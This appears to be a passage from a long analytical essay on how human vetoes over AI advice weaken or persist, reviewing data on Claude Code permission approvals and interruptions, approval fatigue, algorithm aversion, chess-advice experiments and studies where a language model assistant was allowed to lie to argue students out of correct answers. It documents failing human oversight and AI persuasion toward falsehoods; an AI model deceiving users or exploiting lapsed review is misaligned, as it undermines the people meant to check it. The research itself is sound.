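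Neither study compared people who had watched the AI do well with people who had watched it do badly, so the results can't show that a good record weakens the veto. Shaw and Nave varied whether the advice was correct, and Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong. If anything, the results raise the possibility that a fluent answer is enough to weaken the veto without a good record. But participants may already have expected the AI to be reliable, since many people use chatbots that are usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. In that case, giving an answer instead would often be the right response.

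### Approvals and interruptions in real use

The best data from ordinary work come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent by default asked permission before each action, which gave the user a formal veto over that action. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking, and they could interrupt it while it worked.

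Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

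A critic of automation can read this as the engineer's story repeated across thousands of people. As the agent proves reliable, users give up the chance to stop an action before it starts and can only react to it. An interruption works only if someone is watching, and it may come too late if the agent has already deleted the file. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

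Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are still watching. It argues that users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, the success rate does not measure how many of the remaining mistakes the staff noticed.

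The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it first appears. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of these users were objecting to what the agent was doing, but others had reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

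Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the move to auto-approval may be people changing a default setting they never liked. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the figures appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing from the start to let it run.

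To tell which reading is right, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and plant errors in the agent's work. If users are losing oversight, they should catch fewer planted errors as they gain experience, even while they interrupt more. If they have only changed their method, their catch rate should hold steady or improve, and they should interrupt mainly on turns where the agent has made a mistake. Timing also matters, because stopping a bad command before it runs is better than stopping the agent afterwards.

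Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the closest thing to such a test. It announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts, so the company had an interest in showing that people review those prompts badly. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

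The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, which may have made them careless. The study also compared early and late moments in a session, so it cannot show whether a user with 750 sessions is worse than a beginner, and it tested approvals rather than interruptions. Still, it is much better evidence of a failing veto than the same announcement's figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

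The case for deferring only partly justifies what the testers did. By the rule of succession, after 50 harmless prompts the chance that the next one is harmful is about 1 in 52. Another harmless command is therefore likely, but that is a poor reason to approve it without reading it, since reading takes seconds and a bad command can destroy days of work. The justification is stronger after several thousand harmless prompts, because the risk is lower and the time needed to read them all has added up.

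Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. This supports the view that users have moved their attention to the decisions that matter most to them. But a user may reject a plan simply because they want something different, and users know more about their own wishes than the agent does. The engineer's veto has to work on questions where the system usually knows more than the engineer.

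### Why people approve

Growing trust and what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" both make people approve more, but they are different explanations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. Those answers fit growing trust. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

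The interviews suggest how these causes mix. One developer, who had three hours to deliver something, decided to read none of the code and ship it if it worked when tested. Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests all began to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The survey does not measure how much each cause contributes, because respondents were describing themselves and could choose several answers.

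The explanations predict different behavior. If fatigue is the cause, a break should restore a reviewer's attention however good the agent's record is. If delivery pressure is the cause, people should miss more errors just before a deadline, even from an agent they distrust. If trust is the cause, a break should do little, but a visible mistake by the agent should make people start checking again. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits both fatigue and trust, because testers who had seen more prompts were more tired and had also seen more harmless ones.

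About three-quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 70.1% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt such accounts, although they were different people working under different conditions.

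These developers also had a different problem from the engineer's in March. They had stopped looking closely, so they often had no objection to give up. Nothing in their accounts suggests that an agent had repeatedly proved them wrong. The engineer had a similar problem a year later, but it can develop without any surprising answers, after a long run of requests that nobody would have refused.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens after a visible mistake. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said of a system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two more, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained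 the problem. On the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

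Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This looks like trust recovering after a single success, since one extra task seems too little to cause that much fatigue. But the 11 tasks came from only six participants, and across the whole experiment people did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The result needs a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

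Dissanayake and colleagues also found that advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users interrupt more because they have developed better instincts for when to step in, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. Programming skill did help, and Bainbridge expected people to lose that kind of skill once a machine did the work. One of the 12 interviewees said that AI now generated all of their code and that their own coding skills were "getting rusty".

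## The case that people still reject too much good advice

The testers who approved dangerous commands and the programmers who missed silent defects accepted too much from an AI. Some researchers think people more often reject too much. In their experiments, people who have formed an opinion tend to keep it even when a better judge disagrees. If that is typical, the engineer's year of unread approvals is unusual, and wind farms lose more from vetoes like hers in March, when she rejected a correct order, than from approvals like those. In the invented figures for her first month, she blocked 12 good recommendations to stop 8 bad ones.

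### Why distant advice suffers most

Psychologists call the habit of giving too little weight to other people's advice egocentric discounting. A person knows the reasons behind her own opinion but few of the reasons behind the adviser's, so her own looks better supported than it is. On this view, she also gives advice less weight the further it is from what she already thinks, so she discounts counterintuitive answers most.

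Suppose the engineer estimates how many weeks a bearing will last. Her estimates are typically off by 20 weeks and the system's by 10. If the two sets of errors are independent, follow a bell curve and lean neither way, the most accurate combination gives the system's estimate a weight of

20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8.

In this formula, the weight on advice does not depend on how far apart the two estimates are. If her estimate is 30 weeks and the system's is 35, she should settle on 34. If the system's is 80, she should settle on 70. Someone who gives nearby advice the correct weight of 0.8 but distant advice only 0.2 would settle on 34 in the first case and 40 in the second, 30 weeks short of the best estimate.

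A huge gap between the system's answer and the engineer's can be a good reason to suspect the system if it sometimes produces nonsense, for example because a sensor has failed. But the engineer's own blunders produce huge gaps too. A huge gap means that one of them has probably made a large mistake, and she needs to know whether she or the system makes such mistakes more often before she can judge which answer is wrong.

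Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, measured how much people underweight an AI's advice. In the experiment, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and then revised their estimates. Here the weight of advice was how much a student raised their estimate for the suggested answer, as a share of the largest increase possible. On average, the students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved, and they would have scored better by trusting it more.

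The students did take the adviser's record into account, though. They learned the correct answer after each question, and for every 10-point rise in the accuracy they could infer from earlier answers, they gave the chatbot's advice about 6 points more weight. They also gave advice more weight on topics they found uncomfortable. Whether Zhang labelled the adviser an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no significant difference, so most of the students' underuse of advice seems to come from how people treat advice in general.

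### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other research has found that people resist advice from machines in particular. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, even though the algorithm usually forecasts better. Some participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts. All participants then chose whether to tie their payment to the algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human.

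Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. If an algorithm gets 2 of 20 forecasts wrong and a human gets 4 wrong, someone who counts each of the algorithm's mistakes three times will count 6 against the algorithm and 4 against the human, and choose the worse forecaster. Judging the algorithm somewhat more harshly can be reasonable, since a person may learn from a mistake that an unchanged program will repeat. But that favours the human only if the human is likely to become more accurate than the algorithm.

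A counterintuitive answer looks like a mistake until somebody checks it, so users could also lose confidence in an adviser because of its best work. This is an inference, since the mistakes in these experiments were real.

Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. In six experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were estimating a number from a picture or forecasting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. It made no difference whether they saw the two kinds of advice together or separately.

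Both findings can be true because the experiments put people in different situations. Logg and colleagues point out in a footnote that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, although others have cited it as a finding about how often people use algorithms in general. Participants also preferred the algorithm's estimate less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

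Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. This complicates the case for giving experts the veto, because they are better placed to catch a bad recommendation but may also reject more good ones.

The engineer meets all three conditions. She is an expert, she is choosing between the system's answer and her own, and over the months she will see the system make mistakes. So her employer has little reason to expect her to favor the algorithm as lay people did when guessing about songs.

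Later research has found mixed attitudes to algorithms. In *In Praise of Computation* (2025), people who faced a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, and many others were unmoved. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which people strongly preferred human advice if they had to decide whether to follow it, as someone with a veto does. The preference faded if they only had to evaluate the advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people adapted to the advice they received but still used it less than they should have.

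None of this means that employers should abolish the veto. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Customers may also like to know that somebody is in charge. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that involving a human adviser benefited customers of an AI-based service largely by making the advice more appealing. People may not take good advice at all unless humans keep a little control over it.

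### Chess players who kept their own answers

The clearest case of skilled people ignoring a better judge comes from a study of tournament chess players whose advisers were human. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) tested 102 regular tournament players in Lebanon. Each judged 20 positions from past games, deciding whether White or Black had the advantage and whether it was slight or large. After every ten positions, players saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and could change their own. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it was right.

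In one round the adviser was an International Master rated 2,335, higher than any participant, who judged about 75% of the positions correctly. In the other round the adviser was a casual player who judged about 15% correctly. The researchers told roughly half the participants which adviser they had, and told the rest only that the two were equally likely.

| | Weaker half of players | Stronger half of players |
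|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the master's answers | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct afterwards | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further gain they could have made by following the better judge | 30.0 points | 22.0 points |
| Kept their own answer when they knew they disagreed with the master | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| Adopted the master's answer in those disagreements | 39.2% | 42.5% |

Players who knew they disagreed with a master kept their own answer around half the time, even though the master was much more likely to be right. If the master's and player's errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the master would be right in about 72% of disagreements with a weaker player, and the player in about 12%. With a stronger player, the figures are about 69% and 16%. In the remaining disagreements both would be wrong, which is possible because there were four options.

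Weaker players had the most to gain from advice, but they improved by the same 9.6 points as stronger players, so they missed more of the possible gain. With a known master advising them, they disagreed with the advice more often than stronger players did, and the answers they kept were worse. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference, since they kept their own answers in a slightly smaller share of disagreements. In another 12% of disagreements, they moved closer to the master's answer without adopting it. This usually replaced one wrong answer with another, though a compromise can be sensible when estimating how many weeks a bearing will last.

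Bouacida and colleagues did not expect players to ignore so much advice, so they planned the comparison of losses only after running the experiment. Among players who knew which adviser they had, the gap in losses between the weaker and stronger halves was small enough to be due to chance. It is much more certain that both groups wasted good advice than that the weaker group wasted more of it.

Players mostly ignored the casual player's advice when they knew who it came from. When they did not know, the researchers found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. It is still unclear why players were reluctant to take advice. Those who said they liked being in control were no more likely to keep their own answers, which counts against one obvious explanation.

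The researchers avoided computer advice because chess players have treated engines as the gold standard since the program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same players might have deferred to an engine immediately. They also knew the master only by a rating and had never lost an argument to this adviser. So the experiment shows how stubborn people can be before they have a record of disagreements with an adviser, while the engineer's story is about what happens once they have one.

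When people see the advice may also matter. These players committed to an answer before they saw it, and people may become attached to an answer they have worked for. In the film-question experiments, many participants probably had no answer of their own when the AI supplied one. The same person could cling to an opinion she has already formed and readily accept an AI's answer when she has none. But Bouacida and colleagues say it is unclear whether answering first makes people take less advice or more.

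### The learning trap

A disagreement record could overcome this stubbornness, but only if people see it. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, two professors of management science, modelled a case in which people may never see it. As Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes it, a person supervises a machine that makes repeated high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. If a doctor rejects a recommended biopsy, there is no result, so the doctor's opinion of the machine doesn't change.

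A simplified example with invented numbers shows how distrust can then persist. A doctor thinks a series of scans look harmless, but the machine recommends a biopsy each time. If the machine is good, 30% of these patients have a tumour, compared with 2% if it is poor. The doctor will perform a biopsy only if the chance of a tumour is at least 10%.

Suppose the doctor starts out 20% sure that the machine is good. The chance of a tumour is then

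0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%.

That is below 10%, so the doctor doesn't do a biopsy and learns nothing from the case. The doctor then makes the same calculation and the same decision for the next patient, and would still do so after a hundred more.

A doctor who starts out 30% sure that the machine is good estimates a 10.4% chance of a tumour and goes ahead with the biopsy. If it finds a tumour, the doctor's confidence in the machine rises to about 87%. If it finds nothing, that confidence drops to about 23%, the estimated chance of a tumour in the next such case falls to 8.6%, and this doctor also stops testing. Even a good machine's recommendation turns up no tumour in 70% of these cases, so a doctor who was willing to try a good machine has a 70% chance of abandoning it after a single biopsy.

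Neither doctor is prejudiced against machines, and each makes a reasonable choice for the patient at hand. The harm comes from never treating a case as a chance to learn. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the supervisor can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely, or can end up wrongly believing that the machine is better. Missing results could hide a poor machine's mistakes. When it advises against a biopsy and the doctor agrees, nobody finds the missed tumour that day.

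Real doctors do find out about some missed tumours later, so people who reject good advice are rarely as cut off from feedback as they are in the model. The model also doesn't measure how often people get stuck this way. But it shows how much the engineer's story depends on her manager's decision to send a crew up in March despite her veto. An AI's surprising correct answers can weaken a veto only if somebody acts on them or checks them.

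### Preferring a human and following a machine

Even people who say they distrust AI advice may follow it. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes three investment experiments that the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran with more than 1,250 people. Most participants said they preferred a human financial adviser to an AI. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. The AI's advice changed their investments about as much as the human's did.

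In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems useful.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), a poster on two earlier-reported studies of the same kind, reports both participants' preferences and how much advice they took. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average was 56.78, only a slight lean towards people. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that participants moved, on average, a little under halfway towards the advice. Participants with strong preferences took more advice from the kind of adviser they favoured.

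These results weaken the evidence for algorithm aversion based on people's stated preferences. They do not show whether participants took too much advice or too little, because, as Antipov reports, the psychologists did not test how accurate or profitable the advice was. Whether moving 43% of the way towards the advice is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is.

In another investment experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better, so it was clear which advice was good. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less effect. Telling participants that the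 chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone stubbornly resists advice. People's resistance probably depends on their experience and whether they already have an answer. Tournament players had years of training and had just worked out an answer, while someone comparing two unfamiliar funds may have little opinion to defend. An expert with a veto starts out more like the chess players, though that may change after she loses a string of arguments.

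### Where the three views part

The case for deferring and the case that the veto is being lost both assume that people learn to defer to an adviser that keeps proving them wrong. If people mostly keep their own opinions, this learning is slower and rarer than both cases assume. Testing it requires experiments that give people advice repeatedly and show them the correct answers, because a single round can't show whether they learn to defer.

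The views also differ on what is lost when people give way. The engineer's objections are worth hearing if something distinguishes the correct ones, as the leaking oil did. If nothing does, or if the system becomes so good that she rarely has a correct objection, little is lost by silencing her.

Someone can think the engineer should defer to the AI on bearings but not on whether to close an ageing wind farm, where no inspection will reveal the right answer. Critics of automation fear that the habit of signing off on the AI's advice will spread to such decisions anyway. People who worry more about stubbornness might welcome some of that spread.

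A record of correct answers may also be weak evidence of honesty, since a dishonest adviser could build one too. A critic can therefore accept every figure in the record and still want a working veto.

Finally, the three sides disagree about how much procedure can help. One option is to collect the human's and the AI's judgements independently and combine them by a fixed rule. This might use the engineer's knowledge without letting her stubbornness or deference decide the result, but she would still have to form a judgement worth collecting, and she had stopped doing that by the second year.

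## Whether people learn to give up their own objections

The chess players kept their own answers about half the time when a master they had never argued with disagreed. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing whether losing arguments changes how often people keep their answers, in conversation experiments published in November 2026.

### Two lost arguments

The 30 questions each had two possible answers and covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether a real billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that the 123 students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

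For the first four conversations, the researchers used the two right answers and the two wrong answers that each student felt surest of. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 91%. An assistant running on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, then argued for the answer the researchers assigned it and was allowed to lie. It agreed with the student in two conversations and disagreed in two.

This design determined each assistant's record in disagreements with the student. The always-right assistant disagreed only with the student's two wrong answers, so it won both times, each time on something the student had felt sure of. The always-wrong assistant disagreed with the two right answers and lost both times. The assistant that was right half the time won one disagreement and lost one. By the rule of succession, the chance of winning the next disagreement was then 75% for the always-right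 assistant, 25% for the always-wrong one and 50% for the third.

In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the student, and it was right for about half the students. This time the question was one the student had been very unsure of, with an average confidence of 21%. Among students whose assistant had always been right before, 95% adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong.

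With the always-right assistant, the share of students who switched after a disagreement rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. In the fifth, 23 of 24 students (96%) adopted its answer when that answer was false. This resembles the engineer's story, but the evidence is limited. The researchers had not planned to test the rise, and each student disagreed with the assistant in only two of the first four conversations. The 80% and 95% figures therefore come from about 20 students each, and the difference between them is about three students.

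They also had little objection to give up in the last round. Someone with no idea which of two answers is right should follow any adviser who is right more than half the time. Following the always-wrong assistant is harder to excuse. The students who used it had seen it fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still switched from their own answer to the assistant's.

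### Giving up a confident answer

The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant had to talk students out of something they knew. For each of the 420 students, Jones and colleagues based the last conversation on the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each conversation.

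The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer in the last conversation of each experiment. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Last question | Saw results? | AI had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure of own answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure of own answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
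| Experiment 3: sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: sure, correct half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When the assistant had always been right, 67% of students who saw the results gave up a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. This is the best experimental evidence that a record of correct answers can weaken a working veto.

The engineer learned two things from the cracked bearing, that the system could see something she couldn't and that her confidence had been misplaced. Students in both groups found that two of the four answers they had felt sure of were wrong, so they had similar reasons to doubt themselves. Self-doubt alone therefore can't explain the difference of 46 percentage points between the groups, most of which probably comes from what they learned about the assistant.

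Every student who gave way in that last round swapped a right answer for a wrong one, but giving way was reasonable on the evidence they had. The always-right assistant had been right in both of their earlier disagreements. Their own confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They ended up wrong because the researchers had switched the assistant from arguing for the truth to arguing for a falsehood, which no one could have known from its record.

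Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the assistant's answer, with no conversation. Of these, 17% adopted the answer in the last round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A good record still made students more likely to follow the bare message. Among those who saw the results, 25% followed it if earlier messages had always been right, and 6% if they had always been wrong. The chess players also saw their master's answers without reasons, which may be part of why they kept so many of their own. An engineer who reads a persuasive summary with every order is in a weaker position to object than one who sees only "stop" or "leave running".

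Conversation helped people somewhat to tell good advice from bad, but only if they already had a firm view. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from their experiments and estimated how often people gave way to an AI that disagreed with them. People who were 90% confident gave up a right answer about 60% of the time and a wrong one about 77% of the time. At 50% confidence, the figures were almost equal, at 82% and 83%.

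People who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted a little more.

### Does the record create deference or preserve it?

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to GPT-5 or to another participant. Every conversation concerned a question the decision-maker had answered confidently. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone saw the results.

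A perfect record increased deference to the AI much more than deference to human advisers. In the last round, 90% of participants deferred to an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past successes as better evidence about its next answer. The human advisers also explained correct answers badly. When their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. A listener who then learns that this adviser's answer was right has some reason to attribute that to luck.

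However, the AI was persuasive even without a record. In the first conversation, 83% of the people it disagreed with switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the last conversation with an AI that had always been right, 90% switched, but a rise of that size could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". If so, a good record mainly preserves the deference people start with, because the AI avoids the mistakes that would destroy it.

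*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, supports this view. Participants judged statements from a game show with the help of an AI. Those who relied on a poor AI without knowing its quality did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of it. Their performance recovered once the researchers told them how good the AI was.

But the comparison between 83% and 90% probably understates the effect of the AI's record. The AI argued for the truth about 80% of the time in the first conversations but only half the time in the last, which made its task harder. When Jones and colleagues compared the last round with first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for a falsehood, the share of people who gave way rose from 74% to 90%. The increase is probably real, although another reasonable way of making the comparison gives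 a weaker result.

The third experiment also suggests that seeing an assistant's record of correct answers can make people defer to it. Among students whose assistant had always been right, 67% gave up their correct answer if they had seen the results and 38% if they had not. Among those whose assistant had always been wrong, the figures were 21% and 48%. With about 50 students in each group, neither the 29-point increase nor the 27-point decrease is likely to be due to chance.

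These findings fit together if how often people follow the assistant at first depends on how sure they are of their own answers. Unsure students followed it about 90% of the time even without seeing any results, so a good record could hardly raise that rate. Students who were sure followed it less often, leaving more room for a good record to change that. The record had the most effect when people felt sure the advice was wrong, which is when a veto is most useful.

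### When nobody learns who was right

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no useful difference. In the second experiment, 89% of students gave way to an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four, about the same share as for one that had always been right. In the third experiment, more students gave way to confident answers from the always-wrong assistant than from the always-right one, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

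In the second experiment, the students reported that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes than the others. They also resisted false arguments more than true ones in the early rounds, when they felt sure about the questions. But they did not carry this suspicion over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep an answer but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

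The students' early conversations contained equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, so the students could not learn anything from how often the assistant agreed with them. People can learn from this outside such an experiment, and *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether they do.

In the first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. The first 20 were cases on which most people feel confident. The model agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group, but in every group it was right on 70%. Participants were not told which predictions were correct.

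In the ten harder cases that followed, workers switched to the model's answer more often if it had agreed with them more on the first 20, whether the model was right or wrong. For workers who answered the first 20 as the majority did, the model that disagreed most did so in 12 cases and was right in 6 of them, so it was exactly as accurate as they were. Workers thought it less accurate and less competent than the model that always agreed.

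Until somebody checks the answers, a system that only repeated the engineer's opinions would gain her trust faster than one that surprised her, though the first system would never catch her mistakes.

Learning how accurate a model is can quickly change how much people rely on it. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers their model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. From then on, accuracy affected how much the workers relied on the model, and earlier agreement had no clear effect. Among those who learned that their model was 80% accurate, the workers it had often contradicted followed it slightly more than the others did. That difference could be chance, but Lu and Yin plausibly suggest that these workers may have suspected they were bad at the task.

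In their third experiment, Lu and Yin found that workers who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about relied on it less after it contradicted them on other such cases, but workers who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about did not. They warn that people who feel unsure of a subject may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know.

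### How trust moves from one result to the next

Five conversations are too few to follow learning in detail. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds with immediate feedback. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

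The AI was overconfident for one group of participants, underconfident for another, and neither for a third. Accuracy in these three groups rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten. For a fourth group, the researchers reversed the signal so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. Accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Many people struggle to learn from feedback that contradicts a basic assumption about how advice works.

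Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a small mathematical model. It uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If the AI states confidence c, the person's belief v that it is right is given by

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c.

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the AI's stated confidence. After each result she changes both:

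new b = b + α(g − v)

new w = w + α(g − v) × log-odds of c

The result g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so g − v measures how surprised she is. The learning rate α sets how much that surprise changes v.

Participants' starting values averaged about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so a typical participant would have thought the AI 83% likely to be right when it reported 80% confidence. The surprise is then 0.17 if the answer is correct and 0.83 if it is wrong. If the learning rate is 0.1 in both cases, one correct answer raises her estimate for the next such prediction by less than one percentage point, and one wrong answer lowers it by almost four.

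This gives a reason why trust in a chatbot might start high and mainly fall, since people who already expect it to be right learn little when it is. The same equations show why counterintuitive answers could raise trust so much when they prove correct. If the engineer gives the system only a 10% chance of being right about a turbine, its success produces a surprise of 0.9, as large as the surprise of a mistake by an adviser she thought 90% reliable. This extends the model beyond what Li and Steyvers tested, since their participants had no real answers of their own to defend. Their model also lets each person's learning rates differ between right and wrong answers, so the sizes here are only illustrative.

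*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports similar modelling of people trying to spot deepfakes. Their willingness to agree with an AI depended on their trust in it, which changed with what they expected of it. They performed no better or worse when they saw the advice after making a first judgement than when they saw it alongside the image or video.

The equations assume that people adjust a little after every result, but people may not. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants saw whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same figure as before.

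Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with a formula much like the rule of succession, except that it counted each person's starting opinion as a larger number of imaginary results. On average, people changed their opinions about half as much as the formula required, but when they changed them at all, they did so by about the full amount. An average that looks like slow, steady learning can therefore come from people who ignore most results and occasionally respond fully to one.

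People were more likely to change their estimate when a result was further from what they expected, which fits the idea that surprising answers matter most. Participants who never changed their estimate had seen equally surprising results, and by the end of a task their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

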